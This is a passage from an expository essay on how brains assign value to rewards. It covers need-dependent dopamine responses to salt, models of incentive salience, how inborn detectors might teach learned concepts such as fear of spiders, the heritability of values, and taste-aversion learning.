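The predictions come from training. The body sets the weights, w, and can change them at any time. Suppose the weight for sugar is always +1, while the weight for salt is −1 when sodium is normal and +1 when it is low.

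| Lever | Predicted salt | Predicted sugar | Worth with normal sodium | Worth when short of sodium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt lever | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Sugar lever | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Third lever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the salt lever changes, and it changes immediately, although the rat has learned nothing new. The last two columns match the rats' behavior before and after the injections.

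The predictions themselves can come from ordinary TD learning, with one error for each kind of reward:

error for salt = salt received + γ × salt predicted next − salt predicted now

Learning here depends on how much salt arrived, so the rat learns as much from a disgusting squirt as it would from a pleasant one. It stores the fact that salt is coming without storing that the salt is bad. Byrnes's short-term predictors, each of which learns to predict its own inborn signal, would keep the predictions separate in a similar way.

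Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, developed this idea into a general model. They show that with fixed weights it gives the same values as ordinary TD learning, so it should explain the monkeys' responses to juice equally well. The two give different values when a need changes. The model also addresses the weakness that Schultz and colleagues saw in a single error signal, which is that a thirsty animal might learn to approach food.

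If the brain works this way, individual dopamine neurons should respond more to some kinds of reward than others, beyond any difference in how much the animal wants them. Millidge and colleagues looked for this in older recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted juice or banana. Some neurons responded most to the juice pictures and others to the banana pictures, and their responses also reflected how much the monkey valued each reward. The researchers call this test preliminary, which seems right because the data come from one monkey.

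### Rescaling the value of a cue

Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a different solution, which keeps the single stored value but adjusts it when the animal meets the cue again. They call the result *incentive salience*, meaning the pull that a cue has at that moment. A factor κ (kappa) represents the state of the body and brain, and it acts only on r, the reward tied directly to the cue:

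- multiplying: pull = κ × r + γ × V(next)
- adding: pull = r + log κ + γ × V(next)

When κ is 1, both versions reduce to the ordinary learned value. Multiplying suits cases such as hunger, where a cue for food becomes more or less attractive. It can't explain the salt lever, because with r = −1 and κ = 5 it gives −5, which predicts that the rat will avoid the lever even more. Adding gives −1 + log 5, or about +0.6, so the lever becomes attractive.

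Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying by a negative κ could turn bad into good, but would reverse the order of preferences. If three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the most disgusting one the best. Adding 4 makes them worth 3, 2 and 1, so the least disgusting becomes the most attractive, which the researchers consider more realistic.

Because κ does not act on V(next), cues further from the reward should change less. Suppose cue A is followed by cue B and then by sugar worth 1, with γ = 0.9. In the ordinary state, B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.9. If κ rises to 3, B's pull rises to 3 while A's stays at 0.9. In the separate-predictions model, B would also rise to 3, but A would rise to 2.7.

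To test their prediction, Zhang and colleagues trained rats on a sequence of cues ending in sugar. They gave some of the rats repeated large doses of amphetamine and waited a month for lasting changes in the dopamine system to develop. They then recorded from the ventral pallidum with and without a fresh dose. The drug treatments mainly strengthened the response to the cue just before the sugar, as their model predicts. A bodily need such as sodium shortage, though, might affect distant cues differently than drugs do.

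### Predicting the outcome itself

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the κ model requires information that a single stored value does not contain. To apply the right κ, the brain must know that the lever predicts salt and not sugar, and it must separate the reward tied directly to the cue from all the reward expected later. They say the model captures the change without explaining how the brain produces it, which is partly a criticism of Berridge's own earlier work.

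They propose that a cue calls up a prediction of the particular outcome, which the brain then values according to the body's present state. If we leave out discounting, the formula is:

V(now, body) = r(now, body) + Σ P(next | now) × r(next, body) + Σ P(later | now) × r(later, body) + …

Each P is the probability of reaching a situation from the present one, and each r is what that situation is worth to the body as it is now. For the salt lever, the sum is 0 + 1 × r(salt, short of sodium), which is +1 if the brain can tell that salt would be good. The formula does not explain how the brain can tell this before the rat tastes any, and Dayan and Berridge wrote that no one had yet proposed a complete algorithm.

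Such a prediction need not involve elaborate planning. In a 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill, rats that had lost their neocortex still showed revaluation when they became short of sodium. Perhaps the cue simply activates some of the brain's response to the taste. This doesn't mean the animal mistakes the cue for the reward. In another experiment, hungry rats learned that the arrival of a second rat meant food was coming. They approached and groomed the newcomer but did not try to eat it.

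Presenting two cues in sequence before salt would distinguish the models. The experimenter could change the rat's need for salt, or teach the rat that the second cue no longer leads to salt.

| Model | The rat becomes short of sodium | B stops leading to salt, and the rat learns this without meeting A |
|---|---|---|
| One stored value | A and B stay repellent | B changes, A does not |
| κ model | B changes at once, A does not | B changes, A does not |
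| Separate predictions, weighted by need | A and B change at once | B changes, A does not |
| Full planning with a world model | A and B change at once | A and B change |

Some evidence suggests that distant cues resist revaluation. In Rescorla's experiment, a tone that signalled a cue for food kept its effect after the food became less attractive. This fits the κ model better than separate predictions, under which the tone's value should have changed too. But the tone had never directly preceded food, and the food may have lost its appeal in a way that κ does not cover, so the salt test with two cues would be a fairer comparison.

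Dayan and Berridge offer another possible reason why some cues resist revaluation. With long training, the predicted outcome may become vaguer, so that a cue that once predicted watermelon comes to predict only "something juicy". If the animal is then put off watermelon, the cue keeps its appeal. They compare this to smelling food in the street and feeling hungry without knowing what the food is. General information can still change a vague prediction. Someone who reads that street food in London is unhygienic may find the smell less tempting there, whereas a stored value would not change until the person had eaten some.

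Rats seem to be less flexible when they have to act to get salt. In several earlier experiments, rats that had learned which action produced salt did not choose it more when they became short of sodium, until they had tasted salt in that state. Dayan and Berridge suggest that predicting an outcome from a cue may use different brain processes from choosing an action. Daw and colleagues propose that it is also possible that the planning system estimates the new value correctly but with too much uncertainty, so habit controls the choice until a taste removes that uncertainty. The lever experiment shows that rats were attracted to the salt cue, which doesn't necessarily mean that they would work to obtain salt.

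### Where the weights come from

The weights of −1 and +1 in the worked example were simply chosen to fit. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the body's set points instead, and define *drive*, D, as the distance from them:

D(H) = the m-th root of Σ |h* − h|ⁿ

Here H is the body's present state, h is the level of one quantity, h* is its set point, and n and m are numbers that shape how drive grows. The reward from an outcome that changes the body by K is the drop in drive:

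r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With one need and n = m = 1, drive is the distance from the set point. If a rat is at its set point for sodium, one unit of salt raises the distance from 0 to 1, and the reward is −1. If it is one unit short, the same salt lowers the distance from 1 to 0, and the reward is +1. These are the two weights in the example.

The theory also predicts that salt is worth less when the rat gets more than it needs. If the rat is one unit short and gets two units, it ends up one unit over, so the reward is 0, whereas a fixed weight of +1 would make two units twice as good as one. Other needs can also reduce a reward's worth. With n = 4 and m = 2, a drink that takes a thirsty animal from three units short to two is worth 9 − 4 = 5. If the animal is also three units short of food, the same drink is worth only about 2.9. In the separate-predictions model, hunger doesn't alter the worth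 of water unless the modeller makes the weight for water depend on hunger.

Dopamine recordings support the idea that the reward signal itself depends on the body's state. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, their dopamine neurons fired below their resting rate. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks of activity than the researchers had seen for sugar.

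But a reward that changes with the body's state does not by itself explain why the rats want a lever they had avoided. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate their theory with a model-free learner, which stores the rewards it has received and would keep avoiding the lever until it tasted salt again. The theory could explain the result if the lever predicted an amount of sodium and the brain put that amount into the formula as K. That would combine their definition of reward with the separate predictions.

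### Hunger, money and rank

Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that feeding rats until they were full also quickly reduced their dopamine response to a food cue, without any new pairing of cue and food. This is weaker evidence than the salt test, because a rat has usually been both hungry and full before and could have learned what food is worth in each state. Salt may also be an extreme case, since *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* suggests that it is the only food known to switch from punisher to reinforcer with the body's needs.

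Money meets no bodily need directly, so if need-weighting applies to it at all, it must work through the things money predicts. Suppose a banknote predicts food with strength 0.5 and other goods with strength 0.5, and all weights are 1. The note is worth 1. If hunger raises the weight for food to 3, the note is worth 2, a restaurant voucher rises from 1 to 3, and a cinema ticket stays at 1. Since one need or another is usually unmet, money's worth should vary less than a voucher's, much as Skinner argued for generalised reinforcers. Like the means account, the model has trouble explaining Mill's miser, because the weights should fall as his other desires fade.

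The models differ on how much hunger would increase money's appeal. In the κ model, the effect should be small, because a banknote usually comes well before the meal. With a planner, hunger would make money more attractive if it could buy food now, but not if the person could spend it only next week, after the hunger has passed. With separate predictions weighted by today's need, hunger would make next week's money more attractive too, but only if value could pass back over such a long delay.

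The rat experiments do not show which of these is true of people. *Craving money?*, a study of gambling, models the craving a gambling cue causes as depending on the cue's stored value, which increases with the chance of winning and the size of the prize. A model like this can explain why a person with many past wins craves gambling more, but hunger would not change the stored value. A direct test would offer hungry and well-fed people the same work for money, food vouchers or book vouchers, some usable at once and others only a week later. However, even a clear effect might come from experience, because most people have handled money while hungry. A human equivalent of the salt test would require a need that the person had never felt while using money.

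The relevant state may be in the brain's reward system rather than the rest of the body. Zhang and colleagues use κ for the effects of drugs as well as appetites, and note that these effects sometimes extend to other rewards. Some people addicted to cocaine also become hypersexual, and some compulsive gamblers have other addictions. A change that made dopamine neurons respond more strongly to many cues could make money more attractive without making the person need anything it buys.

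Rank is harder still to fit into these models. Keramati and Gutkin's set points are for physical quantities, and if rank had a set point, a promotion beyond it would be unpleasant. Social contact is a more plausible need, given the Dulac laboratory's findings on isolated mice. If rank matters partly because it brings friendly attention, a few days alone should make signs of rank more attractive, even to someone whose position has not changed. Signs of rank that bring obedience but no social contact should gain much less appeal.

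## Fear of spiders: an inborn detector that trains a learned concept

The salt lever became attractive because the rats had linked it to a taste, and taste reaches the brainstem along nerves that every rat is born with. No such nerves exist for debt or promotion, so people have to learn what these are, and the cortex stores what they learn in a form that differs from one brain to the next. If inborn signals lie behind adult wants, something must let the hypothalamus and brainstem react to learned ideas that the genes don't specify. Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*, and one of his simplest examples is fear of spiders. Someone with this fear reacts to seeing a spider on the wall, but also to hearing that there is one behind them, where they can't see it.

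### Why genes can't point to a concept

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes compares the knowledge in the cortex to a vast list of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Learning that an acquaintance finds you attractive feels good, so the brain must somehow pick out the combination of entries that represents this news without any labels.

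Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't directly pick out learned ideas in the brain. He compares genes to engineers who want an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineers can't write code that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody knows where or how the network will store its idea of a tree. Turner thinks genes face the same problem with a brain that hasn't yet learned anything, so they can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, cheating on a partner, or someone else's higher status. They can specify a circuit attached to the retina, because the retina's cells lie in predictable places. On this view, genes could specify a crude detector for cute faces but not one for the idea of a baby.

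Turner argues against the idea that every brain stores a given concept in roughly the same place, where an inborn circuit could find it. The functional areas of people blind from birth develop very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the idea of a person would miss it in them. Yet he thinks blind people care about others, so that circuit can't be why people care. Byrnes adds that even if most people keep their idea of death in the same millimetre of cortex, it will involve different neurons in each of them. Small children have no idea of death at all.

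The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that the same reasoning would imply that genes can't build hearts, since they never scan a finished heart to work out how to build one. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope answer that their claim concerns how a fixed circuit can find something inside a learned model. That seems right, since a heart valve is in the same place in everyone, regardless of experience. The argument is still a judgement about likelihood. Turner put the chance that genes directly reach several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent after one conversation, then lowered it to 3 per cent.

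A commenter on Turner's essay suggests that genes could also shape learning through the body. Animals regulated hunger and sought mates long before they had a large cortex, so genes could have connected the new learning machinery to these older control circuits. The cortex then receives hunger as a sensation and learns what relieves it. This account works well for food, but Turner doubted that it made love for one's family any easier to explain. It seems to help even less with rank, which the body has no obvious way to measure.

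### How the detector could teach the rest of the brain

Byrnes accepts Turner's limit and proposes that genes supply a crude detector that works directly on sensory input. This detector trains a circuit that can find the learned concept wherever it forms in the cortex.

*Two subsystems* explains why a brain would need two visual systems for this. The visual cortex learns from scratch, while the superior colliculus, in the upper brainstem, does fixed calculations on visual input. For a mouse, a dark blob expanding overhead is usually a bird, and mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that detects the blob and makes the mouse run. Byrnes argues that genes could not have built this detector in the visual cortex, because learning determines which of its neurons, if any, come to represent dark blobs. Fruit flies seem to have a similar arrangement for smell, with one pathway to a structure that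 learns and another to one that doesn't.

Suppose a spider scuttles across a cellar floor near a man who is daydreaming about a pop singer. In Byrnes's account, an inborn detector responds to the pattern of shape and movement, and the man's body becomes tense and alert. Because the detector responds to this pattern rather than to spiders as such, a centipede would also set it off, but an odd-looking venomous spider that kept still would not.

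The detector also turns the man's eyes and head towards the movement and forces his attention onto it. Otherwise, his brain would learn to link the alarm to the singer, because he was thinking about the singer when it went off. People can picture a singer's new dress while looking at a swamp, so what the cortex represents need not match what the eyes see. Forced attention makes the two match, so the man is now thinking about the spider.

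The *short-term predictor* can then learn. It takes the concepts active in the cortex as its input and produces a guess about whether the inborn alarm is firing. The alarm itself acts as its teacher. A simple version adds up a weight for each concept in mind, as in the example of the ten-dollar chip:

prediction = w(spider) × x(spider) + w(cellar) × x(cellar)

After each event, the weights of the active concepts change by α × (alarm − prediction). With α = 0.5 and all weights starting at 0, the man's next few visits to the cellar might go like this:

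| Event | Prediction | Alarm | Weight of "spider" afterwards | Weight of "cellar" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the cellar | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cellar, no spider | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the cellar | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Cellar, no spider | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Spider in the cellar | 0.81 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Cellar, no spider | 0.28 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

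At first the cellar gains as much weight as the spider, but it then loses most of it. If a friend now tells the man that there is a spider behind him, the spider concept becomes active and the predictor outputs 0.72, although he has not seen a spider. Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem can act on this output as if the detector had fired, so the man tenses up at the words alone. Cobwebs and the word "spider" could gain weight in the same way. The genes had to specify only the detector, the predictor and a broad bundle of connections from the cortex to the predictor. Because learning picked out the spider concept, the process would also work in a man who was blind from birth and had learned about spiders by touch, provided that some inborn signal fired at the time.

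If the predictor kept learning while the man merely imagined spiders, each harmless daydream would count as a false alarm and halve the weight, leaving it at about 0.02 after five. To avoid this, Byrnes suggests that the predictor learns little or nothing unless the person is attending to what their eyes see. But some phobia treatments assume that repeatedly imagining the feared thing can weaken the fear. If those treatments work by changing this predictor, it must still learn something during imagination.

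Byrnes calls the inborn detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid in my mind", and is a little less sure of the role of attention. More tentatively, he would look for the predictors among small clusters of neurons in the amygdala, the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring lateral septum, and he thinks the teaching signal may arrive as dopamine. Nobody has yet found such a predictor, so his confidence rests on the argument that something must do the predictors' job and on general evidence that brains can learn from teaching signals.

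### Judging a thought by its scores

Each predictor gives the Steering Subsystem one score for a thought, and the subsystem can use the scores from many predictors to evaluate the thought without understanding it.

Suppose the man considers fetching a bottle of wine from the cellar for some friends. A predictor trained by the alarm gives the thought 0.14, one trained by pleasant tastes gives it 0.6, and one trained by friendly company gives it 0.5. If the Steering Subsystem weights alarm at −1 and the other two at +1, the total is 0.96 and the plan appeals to him. If he then remembers the spider, the alarm score rises to 0.86 and the total falls to 0.24. If he has also drunk enough already, so that taste has a weight of zero, the total is −0.36 and he stays upstairs. The weights change with his needs, as in the salt experiment, and the hypothalamus can combine the scores without representing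 what a cellar is. Byrnes thinks the scores must be combined into a single total because a person has to do one thing or another.

On this account, debt would frighten someone only if an inborn signal had fired while they were thinking about debt or something that shares its features. *Two subsystems* includes the sound of screaming among the things people react to from birth, so a child who hears parents screaming at each other over unpaid bills could learn to dread debt long before knowing what interest is. Someone who first met the word in an economics lesson should be able to reason about debt without dreading it, until the thought of debt occurs together with something an inborn detector responds to. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would be hard to test because an adult's idea of debt already includes cold houses and angry people.

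The most important detectors for rank are those that detect other people. Byrnes suggests that inborn responses to faces, voices and ways of walking feed a signal in the hypothalamus that roughly indicates another person is present. A short-term predictor trained on this signal would turn the signal on whenever someone just thought about another person. His explanation of why people want admiration requires such a signal, along with a way of detecting what the other person feels.

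### A program that learned to see hands

A computer vision program shows that a crude inborn cue can be enough to teach a difficult concept. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) set out to explain how babies learn to recognise hands within their first year, even though hands are small, constantly change shape, are often partly hidden and do not stand out statistically in video.

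The researchers gave their program one built-in cue, the *mover* event, which happens when a moving patch of the image touches a still patch and the still patch then moves or changes. When a hand picks up a cup, for example, motion enters the part of the image where the cup stood, then leaves, and that part looks different afterwards. The program could detect this from motion alone, without recognising any objects. It processed unlabelled videos of people doing everyday things and treated each patch that caused a mover event as a probable picture of a hand.

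The first detector trained on these pictures recognised only hands that were gripping something. To widen its range, the program tracked each hand after the event, collecting views of it in other shapes, and learned where hands tend to be in relation to shoulders and arms. It then learned new hand shapes by finding them at the end of familiar arms, and new arm positions by finding familiar hands there. According to Harari (2012), in *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition*, after a few rounds of this its performance approached that of a detector trained on the same videos with full human labelling.

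The program also used this cue to learn to judge where people were looking. People usually look at a thing just before they touch it, so each mover event paired a face with the point where that person was probably looking. The program began this task with a ready-made face detector, as the researchers think babies do. It learned to link the faces to the points, and its accuracy on new faces approached that of adults. No simple detector could pick out gaze, because gaze isn't an object in the picture. Babies begin to follow other people's gaze at about three to six months.

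The choice of cue mattered. *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts*, the researchers' summary of the work, notes that motion in general picked out too few hands to learn from. Harari also tried standard methods that look for conspicuous or informative parts of an image, and none of them learned about hands on its own, even from large amounts of data. A detector trained on a person's view of their own hands did worse than the mover version and didn't carry over to hands handling objects. A later paper from this line of work, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), reports that models learn more complex visual concepts better when they start from early ones such as these.

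In the program, the mover cue acts as Byrnes's inborn detector and the hand detector as a short-term predictor. The match is incomplete because the hand detector learned from image patches rather than from a stock of concepts, and nothing in the program was good or bad for it. The program shows that a crude teaching signal can lead a learner to a concept it would otherwise miss, which is the step Turner's argument makes hard to explain. It doesn't show that the signal could make the concept matter to the learner.

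### Evidence for inborn detectors

Babies turn their eyes towards face-like patterns immediately after birth, when the cortex is immature and shows little activity. The review *Fast Detector/First Responder* describes a widely discussed explanation, the two-process theory, in which an inborn system below the cortex draws babies to faces and the cortex gradually becomes expert at recognising them. Byrnes proposes a very similar process for spiders.

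Recordings from monkeys seemed to place the first system in the superior colliculus. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, found 216 neurons there that responded to pictures. The fastest responses were to three dark blobs on a bright oval, a pattern simple enough for genes to specify. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, proposed that the superior colliculus holds an inborn template of this kind.

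Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, tested the idea more strictly and complicated it. They recorded 222 neurons in two adult macaques while showing 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and manufactured objects. They matched the five sets for contrast, size and fineness of detail so that these features could not explain a preference for faces. About 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, roughly half of the neurons distinguished between the categories, and almost all of these preferred faces. Areas of cortex that specialise in faces need 80 to 100 milliseconds. By 60 milliseconds, a computer could tell faces from other things with 80 per cent accuracy from the combined activity of the neurons.

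The researchers then used a drug to silence the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex. Neurons in the superior colliculus stopped responding to pictures of any kind, even though the nerve fibres that run there straight from the eye were still intact. The face detector in the superior colliculus therefore seems to get its information by way of the cortex, most likely from the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive visual signals. The finding appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2024.

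*Does face detection in the superior colliculus rely on input* offered two other explanations. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can still react to things they don't consciously see, an ability known as *blindsight*, which suggests that a route around the cortex can contribute to detecting faces. Also, when one side of the visual system loses its input, the superior colliculus on the other side can suppress the one on the affected side, so suppression might have caused the silence.

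In the preprint *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) tested the second possibility by also silencing the opposite superior colliculus, and the visual responses did not return. Silencing the relay had cut the average response to pictures by 98 per cent, from 43 spikes a second to less than one, while the same region's bursts before eye movements continued as normal. Moving, flickering and looming patterns, which should suit the direct fibres best, produced no response either. Blindsight is harder to dismiss, but it may depend on changes in the brain after an injury, whereas the drug experiment tested what the direct route could do soon after the relay was silenced.

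These results weaken the argument that inborn detectors must bypass the cortex, at least in primates. They don't affect the case for the mouse's bird detector, because most of the cells that carry signals out of a mouse's eye connect to the superior colliculus, compared with only about 5 to 10 per cent in primates. Byrnes is unsure that the superior colliculus does these calculations, and suggests a small neighbouring nucleus as an alternative. His theory could also hold if genes can wire a detector to the primary visual cortex, whose large-scale layout is much the same in everyone. Yu and colleagues simulated simple edge detectors like those in this area, and a computer trained on labelled pictures could use their output to separate faces from other pictures with about 80 per cent accuracy. Because the computer needed that training, the simulation doesn't show that genes could set the same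 connections.

The recordings also don't show that the monkeys' face preference was inborn. Both monkeys were adults, and the superior colliculus could have learned the preference from the cortex over years of looking at other monkeys. Yu and colleagues point out that the circuit could explain newborns' interest in faces only if it has similar properties at birth. In the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face detecting brain circuit*, team member Richard Krauzlis suggests that the circuit also drives the development of the cortex's more advanced face recognition. Repeating the recordings in newborn monkeys, with and without the relay, would test both ideas.

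*Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026), another recent preprint, reports one group of neurons that quickly responds more strongly to threatening faces and another that later responds more strongly to fearful ones. If newborns had the first group, a threatening face could act as an inborn teaching signal for ideas such as disgrace.

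The evidence for an inborn detector is better for faces than for spiders. Another commenter on Turner's essay describes a shift in research on snakes and spiders, from an inborn fear towards an inborn tendency to notice such shapes. People who notice spiders more than other things have more chances to connect them with something unpleasant, such as a parent's scream. In Byrnes's account the detector triggers both attention and alarm, while the rival account needs only attention. If a child has often seen spiders without anything bad happening, Byrnes's account implies that the child should come to dislike the thought of spiders, while the rival account implies only that the child should be quick to spot them.

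### How much the cortex learns

The grounding problem is serious only if the cortex learns its concepts. One piece of evidence that it does is that the same scene can look different to people who grew up in different surroundings. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length seem unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A 1966 comparison of 16 societies by Segall and colleagues found that American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while the San foragers of the Kalahari saw no illusion. The usual explanation is that people who grow up among square corners learn to read such angles as depth. The difference shows that experience tunes vision, but experience could also tune a largely prewired cortex.

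Byrnes also argues that genes can't list the brain's connections one by one, because people have about 25,000 genes and something like 100 trillion connections. Another reader weakened this argument in the discussion of Miller's essay by pointing out that a short set of instructions can generate a large and intricate pattern. The genes could therefore lay down a great deal of regular wiring. It is much harder to see how a general rule could produce a particular group of neurons for "payslip", which depends on facts about a society that didn't exist when the genes evolved.

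Miller cites brain-imaging studies that found genetic influences on structure and connections throughout the cortex. He thinks they contradict the assumption, shared by Byrnes and by Turner and Pope, that the cortex starts out random. Byrnes replies that it starts out random only locally. He accepts that genes decide which areas connect to which and give each area its own cell structure, so that different areas tend to learn different sorts of pattern, but he holds that the patterns themselves must be learned. The scans can't show individual connections, so they fit both views. The grounding problem remains either way, because genes that route faces to one strip of cortex and words to another still can't specify which neurons there will represent a rival.

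The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, from Miller's own field, took a different view. They argued that genes leave out whatever the environment reliably supplies. A child will always meet falling objects, so the genes needn't encode gravity in full. Miller worries that calling this "learning" makes researchers stop asking what the result is for. His point is fair, and Byrnes's detectors depend on the same kind of reliability. A crude spider detector can train a useful concept only because, where people evolved, things that scuttled were often worth avoiding.

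### Abstract values that run in families

Miller's main objection is that if genes supplied only a few crude rewards, the same in everyone, and experience did the rest, *heritability* should be low and should fall as people grow up. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a group that goes with differences in their genes. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary. Miller reports an average of about 49 per cent across 17,804 traits in a 2015 review of such studies. Political values are about 40 per cent heritable, and religious and moral attitudes, consumer preferences and ways of investing money are heritable too. The family in which someone grew up often explains little of the variation. Heritability also tends to rise with age. For intelligence, it rises from about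 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood.

Byrnes accepts the figures but thinks his theory predicts them. People differ in their inborn reward signals, so the same experience teaches them different things. He imagines a girl, Alice, whose inborn reactions would make authoritarian politics appeal to her. As a sheltered child she never hears the case for it. By adulthood she has met many people and read many things, and the authoritarian ideas she came across have stuck, so her genes have influenced her politics without containing anything about politics.

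A small model shows how this could raise heritability with age. Suppose that a person's liking for an idea is

liking = g × n + f

where g is an inborn sensitivity, n is the number of times the person has met the idea, and f is a lasting effect of the family. If g varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.1 and f with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated, then

heritability = 0.01n² / (0.01n² + 1)

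Heritability is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20 per cent, after 5 encounters and 4 / 5, or 80 per cent, after 20. These inputs are arbitrary, so the match with the figures for intelligence means nothing, but heritability rises with the number of encounters whatever the inputs are. It would rise faster if people sought out the ideas they were disposed to like.

The reply also requires the inborn part to be fairly rich. Byrnes disagrees with Turner and Pope, who call it "crude". He guesses that writing out the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. No gene makes him like the Charles River, but genes behind his sense of beauty probably contribute, and so would an experience such as a first kiss on its banks. He also thinks the inborn part changes with age through growth as well as learning, as when sex drive rises at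 puberty.

The heritability of investing habits favours Byrnes's reading over the idea that genes act directly on the concept of money. Evolution can't have produced a detector for shares or pensions, so any genetic influence on how people invest must act through something more general, perhaps a sensitivity to loss or a liking for novelty. This heritability is also compatible with the view of money as a means, since people whose genes give them different appetites would plan to buy different things.

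Byrnes's reply doesn't identify which signals do the steering. He doesn't know what inborn reaction would make authoritarian arguments attractive, and calls this an important open question. One way to test his reply is to measure a candidate signal early in life, such as how strongly babies react to angry faces, and see whether it accounts for part of the resemblance between identical twins in their adult values.

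## A flavour blamed for illness that comes later

In Byrnes's account of spider fear, the man is looking at the spider and thinking about it when the predictor learns. But a rat that eats something harmful may not feel ill for an hour or more, and by then it has come across many other sights and sounds. Yet after a single illness it will avoid the food and not the other things. This learned avoidance is called *taste aversion*, or flavour aversion when smell is also involved. It is a hard case of *credit assignment*, the problem of deciding which earlier event, action or thought caused a reward or punishment.

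The psychologist John Garcia came across the effect in the 1950s while studying low doses of radiation. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes how his rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where their water came from plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste. When he put saccharin in the chamber's water, the rats drank much less. Rats can learn such aversions even when the illness comes four to six hours after the taste, and Domjan notes that nobody has found any other kind of learning over delays that long.

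### Why an ordinary trace is too short

Stepwise TD learning can't explain how one illness is enough to make a rat dislike a food. In the juice example, the first trial changed only the value of the delay just before the juice and left the cue's value at 0. A rat that learned this way would first come to dislike whatever it was doing when the nausea began, and it would need more bouts of illness before it disliked the food.

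*Eligibility traces* let value skip these steps. Each cue leaves a mark, e, which starts at 1 and fades. When a prediction error δ arrives, the value of every recent cue changes in proportion to what is left of its mark:

change in value = α × δ × e

If the mark keeps 90 per cent of its strength each second, it falls from 1 to 0.35 after ten seconds and to 0.0018 after a minute. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an error of −1 from the illness, the value of a flavour tasted a minute earlier falls by only 0.0009. After half an hour, the mark's strength is about 4 × 10⁻⁸³.

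A slower trace would last longer:

| Time since the cue | Mark that keeps 90 per cent each second | Mark that halves every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 35% | 99.6% |
| 1 minute | 0.2% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | practically 0 | 50% |
| 3 hours | practically 0 | 1.6% |

The slower trace of a flavour tasted half an hour before the illness keeps half its strength, but the traces of everything the rat has met since are stronger. If the rat met one new thing every minute, the flavour would get about 2 per cent of the blame. A noise heard a minute before the illness would get almost twice as much as the flavour. A brain that uses slow traces therefore needs some way to exclude most events from blame.

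### Tastes for illness, sounds for shock

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, found that rats leave most events out when they learn what to avoid. The rats drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and their licks also set off lights and noise. Some rats then fell ill from lithium or radiation, while others got electric shocks to the feet. When the taste was later tested separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more. The shocked rats did the reverse. Because the pattern reversed with the type of punishment, it can't be explained simply by tastes being easier to learn about or illness being a stronger punishment than shock.

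Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers complaining of too many treatments and others of too few. In *Cues*, Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968) repeated the experiment with food pellets. Rats that were made ill avoided the flavour of the pellets but not their size, and rats that were shocked did the opposite.

Neither experiment had a control group, which left room for another explanation. In 1976 Rescorla and Holland suggested that a shock might make rats warier of any sight or sound for a while, and that illness might make them warier of any taste. In that case the rats need not have linked the cue to the punishment. Domjan and Van Miller found that this effect exists but soon passes. Illness made rats avoid a new taste 35 minutes later but not six hours later. A shock made them avoid a new light or noise immediately afterwards but not five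 minutes later.

Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment whose results such wariness could not explain. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then got lithium, a shock or a harmless injection. The next day, the rats that had been given lithium got a shock, and the shocked rats got lithium, so both groups had experienced shock and illness. Days later, rats almost completely avoided the light if it had come before a shock, and the taste if it had come before illness. Pairing the light with illness or the taste with a shock had no detectable effect.

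A restriction like this makes a slowly fading trace workable. If rats can associate nausea only with tastes, a rat that has eaten one thing in the past few hours will blame that flavour alone, even though many noises have left stronger traces. Domjan points out that fear learning is just as selective, since rats tend to associate shocks with sights and sounds. The restriction isn't absolute, because other researchers have taught rats to avoid a taste paired with shock, though under very different conditions.

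### New flavours and familiar ones

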